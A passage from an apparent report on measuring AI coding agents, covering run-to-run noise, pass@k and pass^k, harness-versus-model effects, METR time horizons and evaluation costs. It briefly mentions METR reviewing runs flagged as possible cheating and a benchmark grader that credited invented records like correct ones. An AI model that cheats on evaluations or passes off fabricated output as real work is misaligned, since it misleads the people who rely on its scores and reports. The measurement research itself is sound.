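One experiment isolated the effect of machine resources on scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of crashes on Anthropic's own servers. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's servers shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's servers allowed brief overruns.

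The engineers then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The crash rate fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The score was six points higher with no limit than under the strict limit.

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended level changed the score no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the crash rate fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four, so the extra memory was helping agents to solve tasks. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software. Under the strict memory limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution,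 whereas a model that programs the mathematics from scratch can still succeed. The limit therefore affects whether the test rewards economy or making use of whatever is available, and a buyer might care about either.

Most leaderboards do not use these extreme settings, and scores varied by just under two points across the moderate ones. The effect was also smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten runs each. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it did not rigorously test other companies' models. It advises scepticism about leads of less than three points until testers have documented and matched their setups. Its engineers also saw scores change with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but did not measure by how much.

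### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe what happens over several runs. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) is 99.97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 33%. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can recognise a good solution and discard the rest, while a company whose agent issues refunds without anyone checking them needs pass^5.

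These formulas give wrong results when applied to a benchmark's average score, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others also averages 80%, but its pass@k and pass^k both stay at 80% however large k is. Real agents fall between these cases. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

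The usual solution is to run each task m times, count its successes c, and calculate both measures for that task before averaging over tasks. For one task,

pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. Bjarnason and colleagues did this with ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified. The table compares their results with what the simple formulas would predict from the average score. (DeepSWE-preview is a model, not Datacurve's benchmark.)

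| Model and harness | Average score | pass@5, predicted | pass@5, measured | pass^5, predicted | pass^5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 88% | 52.9% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 99% | 76.2% | 10% | 49.1% |

Retrying helps much less than the simple formula implies, because many of the failures are on tasks the agent can hardly ever do. But the agent is far more dependable on the tasks it can do, so an agent with a mediocre average score may work well for a company whose work resembles those tasks.

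### Sixty thousand runs of one benchmark

The same experiment shows how much a published score depends on luck. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations on all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores over its ten identical passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

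The 6.0 is the gap between the best and worst of ten rounds, and two rounds usually differ by much less. The standard deviation between rounds was typically 1.5 points, which implies an average difference of about 1.7 points between two rounds of the same agent. A two-point improvement measured from one round of each version is therefore very weak evidence that the agent got better, though a six-point improvement would rarely arise by chance.

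Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the noise and for some combinations increased it. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's barely changed.

None of the three was a leading model, and neither harness shortened the history as commercial ones do, so the noise may differ in current products. Bjarnason and colleagues expect more variation on longer tasks because an early difference has more steps in which to grow. Some evidence supports this. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which has agents work across real business applications, one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although the software started in the same state each time. On the long professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues found that 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, moved between pass, partial credit and fail over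 five runs.

### Has reliability risen with capability?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger models also behave more consistently, which would make repeated testing matter less with every release. It covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent ran 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors, repeating every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

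Their overall score averages three parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, and how well the agent's confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Consistency improved little, but agents became better at stating realistic confidence. Most agents coped well with failing tools, yet many still did worse when someone rephrased the request. The researchers scored rule-breaking separately and found that the newest agents broke fewer rules.

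The last result depends on how the researchers define consistency. For a task on which a share p of runs succeed, the consistency of its outcomes is

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score equals 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails. If an agent improves from zero successes in five runs to four, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, even though it has become more useful. Consistency could therefore have improved slowly in part because agents that used to fail every time now succeed sometimes. The same effect may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues attribute that result to the greater variety of solutions that larger models can find.

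Their definition suits an engineer who wants to know in advance what an agent will do. A customer who wants the work done every time is better served by pass^k, which gives no credit for consistent failure. The study used only one harness per benchmark, so its results may partly reflect those harnesses. It does show that accuracy is a poor guide to some properties that matter in use, such as how an agent responds to a reworded request. A buyer has to test for that separately.

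### More runs or more tasks

Repeated rounds make a score more precise as a statement about the tasks in the benchmark. Most readers want to know about other tasks of the same kind, and for that the benchmark is only a sample. With N tasks and k runs of each, the variance of the score is

V_task / N + V_run / (N × k),

where V_task measures how much the agent's success rate differs from task to task, and V_run is the average variance between runs of the same task. Additional runs shrink only the second term.

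*SWE-agent* (2024) is an early example with the numbers needed to compare the two. It ran GPT-4 six times on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. The six scores were close, between 17.33% and 18.67%, but the agent solved 32.67% of tasks at least once, so it was succeeding on different tasks in different rounds. V_run equals pass@2 minus pass@1, or 0.2389 − 0.1794 ≈ 0.06, and V_task is then about 0.09. As an estimate of performance on similar tasks, the score from one round has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the average of six rounds has one of 1.8. Spending the same money on 1,800 different tasks, run once each, would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points.

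### How much of a score belongs to the model

Adding tasks has limits too, because a ranking may also depend on the harness and the choice of benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separated these influences using 29,923 results from HAL, covering 54 models (counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two), 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks. Its method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the examiner.

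| Source of variation in success or failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Task | 32.8% |
| Benchmark | 25.8% |
| Unexplained, including chance | 23.7% |
| Model | 3.3% |
| Harness | 2.0% |
| Combinations of these | about 12% |

The choice of model can matter even though it accounts for only 3.3% of the variation. Most of the variation comes from differences in task difficulty, which cancel out when every model attempts the same tasks. Combination effects can change a ranking, for example when a model does well only in one harness. The largest combination effect, at 5.2%, is between task and harness. A new harness often changes which tasks get solved without raising the overall score.

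Hardy and colleagues measure a ranking's dependability as the share of variation between scores that reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness had a dependability between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark, while rankings of the models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A leaderboard can therefore be reliable for someone buying a complete agent but unreliable for someone choosing a model to put in their own harness.

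With unlimited tasks on each of b benchmarks, and with h harnesses, the dependability of a model ranking can reach at most

V_M / [V_M + V_MB/b + V_MH/h + V_MBH/(b × h)].

V_M is the variance between models that holds across all benchmarks and harnesses. The other terms measure how far a model's advantage depends on the benchmark, on the harness, and on the combination of the two. The paper estimates the four variances at about 0.61, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.30, so one benchmark with one harness cannot exceed 0.46, however many tasks it has. A second harness raises the limit to 0.56, and nine benchmarks with a single harness raise it to 0.76. Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, is the most extreme of the individual benchmarks. Its model ranking scores 0.148, and infinitely many similar tasks would raise that only to 0.153.

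The data behind these estimates are patchy. Only nine of the 54 models appear on all nine benchmarks, 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on just one, and each benchmark has two or three harnesses. When a harness appears on only one benchmark, the analysis can hardly distinguish its effect from the benchmark's. The estimates are therefore very uncertain. For example, the dependability of rankings across harnesses on Online-Mind2Web is estimated at 0.15, with a range from 0.004 to 0.58. HAL also rarely repeated a run under identical conditions, so the effect of chance can't be separated from the rest of the unexplained 23.7%. On τ-bench, some of the apparent harness effect may come from the ungraded Generalist runs that Liu found in HAL's files.

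The general lesson is more certain than the individual figures because it follows from the formula whenever models suit some harnesses better than others. In a modest outside check, the paper's adjusted model ranking agreed better with four other benchmarks than HAL's plain averages did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. Each comparison involved six to 20 models, too few to be conclusive.

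### When agents outgrow the longest tasks

Precision can also run out because a benchmark has too few hard tasks, as has happened to one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR times human experts on a range of software tasks, then fits a curve for each agent:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / H)^s],

where t is the time a task takes a human and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the agent's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can work.

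METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than H to locate it. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and the number taking humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this was soon too few. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The agent solved so many of the longest tasks that the results gave little evidence of where its success would drop off. METR already runs each task six times, and more runs would have added little because they would have repeated the same few long tasks. From May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

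When data are sparse, the analyst's choices also affect the results more. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced METR's assumption of a steady relationship between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. With this curve, tasks that take humans two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

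The overall trend is better supported than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that mainly affects the longest tasks would change it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given those tasks to more skilled people.

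METR later extended the test in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks fill in the missing upper end of the curve, but METR has to estimate how long many of them would take a person, which introduces a different error.

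In one of the new tasks, which bears on whether strong models will soon supply good tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the same models continued to improve quickly on work that software can check. For now, at least, being able to write code has not made models able to decide what is worth measuring.

### What precision costs

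Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on HAL's 21,730 runs, or $1.84 a run. Some agents were very expensive, and one round of a single benchmark cost $2,829. Five rounds would have cost over $14,000, which explains why so many papers report only one. Some of HAL's listed costs are too high because of the double counting described earlier, but five rounds at half the price would still be a serious expense for a university group.

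Hardy and colleagues suggest saving money by running fewer tasks on each benchmark while keeping all the benchmarks. They put the cost of the full set of HAL evaluations in their data at more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would cost $8,144 and give a model ranking with a dependability of about 0.71. In a separate check, they drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, 500 times, and ranked the models on each sample. These rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, which rose to 0.98 with 30 tasks per benchmark. Small samples are therefore useful for roughly ranking many models, but they don't help a buyer choose between two close rivals, whose order is most likely to be wrong in a small sample. Rankings from small samples also reproduce the faults of the full ranking.

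Repeated runs take staff time as well as computing. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but an evaluation usually takes one to two weeks because servers break, tasks need repair, and several people review the runs that software has flagged as possible cheating.

### Runs and tasks for different decisions

The first four rows of the table come from Bjarnason and colleagues, who assume 500 fixed tasks, typical noise of 1.5 points between rounds, and the same conventional standard of evidence as the earlier sample-size calculations.

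| Decision | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Did a change improve our agent by 10 points on these tasks? | 1 round of each version |
| By 5 points? | 2 rounds of each |
| By 2 points? | 9 rounds of each |
| By 1 point? | 36 rounds of each |
| Which models are stronger across many kinds of work? | About 15 tasks on each of nine benchmarks, preferably in several harnesses |
| Will the agent do one recurring task at least 95% of the time? | 59 successes in a row on that task |
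| Will it do 99% of a wide range of tasks? | About 300 varied tasks with no failures |

Experiments comparing configurations have needed about five rounds of each version, which can detect a gap of roughly 2.7 points. Five successes in a row on one task are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, since an agent that succeeds only 55% of the time would get them in about one of every 20 sets of five attempts.

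The last row also requires nearly perfect tasks. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR calculates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each task length to measure a 99% horizon. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

Some differences are too small to be worth measuring. Confirming a one-point improvement takes 36,000 runs, which would cost about $66,000 at HAL's average price. A team choosing between two versions whose scores are this close can reasonably pick the one that is cheaper to run.

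## Experiments that vary the model and the harness

If one agent outscores another and repeated runs rule out luck, the cause may be a better model, a better harness, or a harness that happens to suit its model. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing either the model or the harness and holding the other fixed. They ran many such experiments in 2026, and the results seem to conflict. Some found gaps of more than 30 points between harnesses, while others found almost none.

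### Separating the model from the harness

The ideal experiment runs every model in every harness on the same tasks, several times, and changes nothing else. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, come close to it with five models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, each attempted three times. They split the average score from one round of runs into five parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run deviation.

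The model effect is how far a model's average over all harnesses lies from the overall average, and the harness effect is how far a harness's average over all models lies from it. The interaction is the difference between a model-harness pair's average and what these two effects predict for that pair. It is positive when a harness suits a model unusually well. The run deviation is the difference between a single run and the pair's average, and separating it from the interaction requires repeated runs of the same pair.

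In this invented example, two models swap places when the harness changes.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Average | 54% | 68% | 61% |

Model B leads by 8 points in Harness 1 and trails by 4 in Harness 2. The model effects are −1 for A and +1 for B, and the harness effects are −7 and +7. Adding the effects for Model A and Harness 1 to the overall mean of 61% gives an expected score of 53%, but Model A scored 50% there, so the interaction is −3. In the other three cells, the interaction is also 3 points, either positive or negative. The harness effect is by far the largest, but it does not contribute to the reversal because it moves both models equally. With two models and two harnesses, the ranking reverses whenever the interaction is larger in magnitude than the model effect.

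Leaderboards often include only some combinations of model and harness. If one company submits Model A in Harness 2 and another submits Model B in Harness 1, A appears to lead by 12 points, even though B is slightly better on average across harnesses.

### Evidence for large harness effects

The biggest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks with SWE-Agent, a harness built for repairing code, and 34% with the leaderboard's Generalist harness. The same change of harness lowered GPT-5's score from 46% to 12% and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected these figures in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Chance cannot explain gaps of this size even on 50 tasks, and the ungraded runs that distorted the leaderboard's τ-bench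 results did not occur here. Kapoor and colleagues found that SWE-Agent scored higher in 11 of 12 such comparisons on this benchmark. But Generalist was not built for repairing code, so the gaps mostly show how much a poorly suited harness can lower a model's score.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed published cases in which someone changed the harness but kept the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points, while the six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. Grok 4 solved 58.6% of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Agent and between 72% and 75% with its developer's own harness. Several cases come from companies describing improvements to their own products, and a company has little reason to publish a harness change that achieved nothing. The survey therefore shows that gains this large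 are possible, but not how common they are.

To test their claim under controlled conditions, they ran three models in three harnesses of their own, twice each, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The full harness reviewed every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
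|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance in scores between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, and pairs of models swapped places in six of nine comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that the full harness beats the minimal one, by 8.5 to 13 points. It is much weaker evidence about how the effects of models and harnesses compare, because the researchers chose three models that were close together on a leaderboard. If these runs were as noisy as those of Bjarnason and colleagues on the full benchmark, chance alone would give three equally good models an average variance of nearly 4, and the observed variance between models was 2.4. Equally good models would also average 4.5 swaps, and six is the most possible with three harnesses, because two models can swap places in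 at most two of the three harness pairs.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covered far more combinations, testing ten models and seven harnesses on 274 general office and engineering tasks. Seven of the models were also tested on 26 tasks involving images or other media. Programs checked each part of the finished work and gave partial credit. For nine of the ten models, the average score on the general tasks differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points. No harness was best for every model, and the ranking of the models changed with the harness. Kimi K3 beat Qwen3.8-27B by 4.4 points in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, but trailed it by 1.7 in Claude Code. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

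### Evidence for small ones

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment of this kind in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, at a computing cost of more than $300,000. Each model ran in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its own developer's harness. After adjusting for differences in benchmark difficulty, they found that model effects had a range of 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the range of 0.087 for harness effects.

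The models in that experiment ranged from GPT-5 nano, which is small and cheap, to Claude Opus 4.6, so a wide range in their scores is unsurprising. The experiment also left most combinations of model and harness untested. Claude never ran in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and GPT never ran in Claude Code, so we can't tell from the results how much a company's harness favours its own models. A range of nearly nine points across harnesses would still be enough to settle many choices between close rivals.

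After repairing the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 remaining tasks. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, the command line. The other two add special tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
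| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success and failure, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%. Only Inkling, the weakest model, depended much on its harness.

In February 2026, METR tested whether its two default harnesses were lowering models' measured performance by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, which their developers had tuned for their own models. METR's ReAct harness is a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. Its Triframe harness generates several possible actions at each step and has other copies of the model rate them. METR resampled the results many times to see how often each harness would give the longer time horizon. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

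Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage, because people normally use them interactively and METR's tasks have no user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help. Time horizon estimates are also imprecise, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. However, quadrupling Claude Code's token allowance hardly changed its result.

Most of these studies don't show whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same one. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured both. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the median comparison, switching harness changed the result on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same agent. They also ran four of the models on about 445 easier tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two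 harnesses, the data ruled out a difference of more than five points. Averaged over the four models, the scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends the model the most text at each step and mini-SWE-agent sends the least.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict comes from which models and harnesses the researchers picked. The published Harness-Bench scores can support either side, depending on what one leaves out. The table gives the gap, in points, between the best and worst average scores on the general tasks.

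| Included | Range between models | Range between harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models and seven harnesses | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| The eight strongest models, all harnesses | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| The eight strongest models, without the harness Nanobot | 5.2 | 1.4 |

With every model included, the choice of model looks far more important than the choice of harness. Without the two weakest models, the two choices matter about equally, but also removing one poor harness puts the model well ahead again. Similarly, on Wang and colleagues' tasks about long patient histories, scores varied more between models than between harnesses when they used all five models, but the reverse was true when they used only the three in their main table.

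This weakens the general claim in the survey by Zhang and colleagues that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks "with comparable frontier models". If researchers select comparable models, the differences between them will be small whatever the harness does. The claim is still useful to a buyer choosing among similar models, but it does not show that harnesses have become more important than models in general.

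Averages also hide how well a harness suits a particular model, and many of the largest gaps come from a mismatch that stops the agent from finishing. Such a mismatch partly explains Qwen3.8-27B's 39-point gap in Harness-Bench. The model scored 25.9 in the harness Goose, where it kept calling a "read" or "read_file" tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models opened files through the command line. In OpenCode, which provides the tool, Qwen scored 65.1. Wang and colleagues found that harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent delivered any answer than in how good the answers were. Answer rates differed by as much as 0.54, while average scores on questions that the agent answered in every harness mostly differed by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

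Small settings can decide whether a model and harness work well together. OpenCode was the best of seven harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B in Harness-Bench, but Liu and Han found that it trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with the same model on their larger set of tasks. In their setup, many of the model's replies hit a length limit and OpenCode did not continue them. Harness-Bench set the limit as high as each model allowed, but the tasks also differed, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A gap like that reflects the testers' setup rather than the harness.

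Very small percentages of explained variation, such as Hardy and colleagues', come from measuring individual passes and failures. Suppose one model solves 50% of tasks and another 60%. Each model's average is 5 points from the overall average of 55%, so the variance between models is 0.05² = 0.0025. The variance of individual passes and failures is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The choice of model therefore explains only 1% of the variation, even though a ten-point lead is large.

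Applying the same arithmetic to the nine average scores from SWE-Bench Pro V2 attributes about 80% of the variation to models, 9% to harnesses, and the remaining 11% to interaction mixed with chance. The earlier calculation gave 2.7% for models and 0.3% for harnesses from the same results. Wang and colleagues used averages from the start, which is one reason their shares are much larger than these: 58% for the model, 12% for the harness, 12% for the interaction and 18% for differences between runs. Both calculations are valid, but the gaps in points are more useful to someone choosing an agent than either set of percentages.

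### Varying what the agent is told

Users can change more than the harness. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied five settings of a single agent on four scientific tasks. The agent had to find a published specialist model, prepare data for it and write the code to run it. Three tasks were to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images, recognise the stretches of DNA that switch genes on, and predict how RNA folds. The fourth was a set of astronomy questions on which the specialist was worse than the agent's own model, so the best course was to ignore the specialist.

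The researchers tested all 432 combinations of the settings on every task, five times each, for 8,640 runs. Where the specialist was better, they scored a finished run by the share of the gap it closed:

G = (agent's score − own model's score alone) / (specialist's score − own model's score alone).

A value of 1 means the agent matched the specialist. The table shows the effect of each setting, which is the difference between the average G at the setting's best and worst levels, divided by the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same configuration.

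| Setting | Levels | DNA | Redshift | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Nothing extra; the specialist's name; how to load and call it; a full recipe | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | Qwen3.5 in three sizes, from 35 to 397 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | None; discarded after each step; kept | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 5, 10 or 20 minutes | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
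| Verification | Four levels, from no request to check the answer to a ban on submitting without a convincing check | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information mattered most on every task, ahead of model size. It also made runs cheaper and faster, and gave the agent a more realistic idea of how well it had done. The effect of extra time depended on the model. All three models finished more often, but the largest got better results while the two smaller ones got worse results on average. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time mainly let the weaker agents pursue a bad approach until they had something to submit.

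A single run was a poor guide to these results. On average over the four tasks, 42% of configurations finished in some of their five runs but not in others. This share ranged from 18% on the astronomy questions to 72% on RNA folding. Even among runs that made a real attempt, differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 54% of the variation in scores.

The ranking of settings does not generalize fully. All three models in the main experiment belong to one family, whereas the information levels run from no help to complete instructions, so a wider choice of models or a narrower choice of instructions could have changed the order. Complete instructions also change what the task tests, because the agent no longer has to work out the method. Information again ranked first when the researchers repeated the experiment with Step-3.7-Flash, a model from another family,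 but the time limit ranked first with Claude Sonnet 5. Information also ranked first when the Qwen models were tested on two medical tasks.

Giving agents a tool for checking their work helped far more than telling them to check it. The most forceful instruction to verify raised the share of runs in which agents compared their answer with reference data only from 19% to 22%. When Wiedmann and colleagues added a tool that scored the current answer against the correct solution, the share roughly tripled, and scores improved on every task for both models that had the tool. Real users seldom have the correct solution, so a practical checker would probably help less. The tool helped little on the astronomy questions. In 99.8% of the main runs, agents used the inferior specialist, which scored 67%, though their own model would have scored 97%.

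### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

If they do, the harness will matter less with each new release, and so will testing combinations of model and harness. The Harness-Bench results offer some support. For each model, Yao and colleagues compared the standard deviation of its average scores in the seven harnesses with its overall average. Across the ten models the rank correlation was −0.76, so stronger models tended to vary less between harnesses. The correlation was −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B, −0.73 for the share of tasks on which an agent earned at least 80% of the credit, and −0.57 on the separate image and media tasks.

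Part of this correlation comes from the method, because a very low score in one harness both increases a model's variation and lowers its average. Qwen3.8-27B looks weak largely because it scored so badly in Goose and Nanobot. In OpenCode it came within a few points of most of the other models. Ranking the models by their best score instead weakens the correlation to about −0.54. This ranking is biased in the opposite direction, because scores that vary more tend to have higher maximums, so the true correlation is probably somewhere between the two figures. Both are uncertain because there are only ten models.

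For tasks on which the agent earned full credit, the correlation was +0.16, in the opposite direction. With ten models, a value that close to zero is best read as no relationship. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, yet the share of tasks it completed fully varied by nine points across harnesses, from 23% to 32%. For GLM-5.3 the range was 13.5 points. The harness still affected whether strong models finished all of a task, even when it hardly changed how much of the task they got right. For a company that can't use incomplete work, sensitivity to the harness has not clearly declined.

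Scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary, which can also make the gaps between harnesses small. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 results, Inkling's scores varied by 7.5 points across harnesses and Kimi K3's by only 1.7. But Inkling had 47% fewer failures in its best harness than in its worst, and Kimi K3 had 42% fewer, so by this measure the two models were about equally sensitive to the harness. GLM-5.3 had 23% fewer, but that was a difference of only about six tasks and could easily be chance.

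Zhang and colleagues argue in their survey that stronger models will not make harnesses matter less, because even a better model cannot respond to an error that the harness never reports. This is true when a harness withholds feedback. But the plain loops that METR tested and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the command line, already return the result of every action, and strong models did about as well with them as with elaborate products. A strong model may need little from a harness beyond essential feedback.

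### Crediting a score to a model

The more decisions a harness makes, the less a score depends on the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in ComtradeBench, which tests whether agents can collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Agents built on Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader was also flawed, because it checked the format of the records and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones.

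The researchers then handed those decisions to the model and compared its records with the true ones. Eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. They had tied when only the grader was corrected, because the harness was still making the decisions. The zeros partly reflect a clerical problem, because the weakest models failed to copy out the records. The team concludes that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions the benchmark is meant to test. An easy way to check is to run a simple script in the same harness. If the script scores high, the harness may be making the decisions.

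A score that depends heavily on the harness can still help someone buying the whole agent. Someone choosing only a model needs to know whether the models' ranking reverses when the harness changes. The smallest experiment that can show this tests two models in two harnesses, running each model-harness pair at least twice to check whether a reversal exceeds ordinary noise.

A company building on rented models may gain only modestly from all this testing. Yao and colleagues selected the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and checked the choice on others. This raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over using one good harness for every model, and left the average score almost unchanged. Harnesses can differ much more in cost. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 2.97 times as much per task in Nanobot as in OpenClaw, another open-source harness, and completed fewer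 tasks fully. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness. Testing one model would therefore not have shown which harness was cheaper for the other.

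## Experiments that improve agents by optimising a score

In the experiments described so far, people wrote the harnesses and used scores to compare them. Developers also let software write new versions of an agent and use a score to decide which to keep. This tests more directly the claim that measurement is decisive. If it is, a search guided by a good score should produce a better agent than the same search guided by a poor one.

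### How the search works

The search repeatedly generates several variants, scores them and makes new variants of the best one. The variants can be answers to one problem, harnesses or models. Searching over answers resembles the best-of-N selection discussed earlier, except that later attempts can build on earlier ones. When the variants are harnesses, an AI agent rewrites the code around an unchanged model. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), for example, a coding agent can look through the code, scores and run records of earlier harnesses before it writes the next one. When the variants are models, the search is training, which usually adjusts a single model after each batch of attempts.

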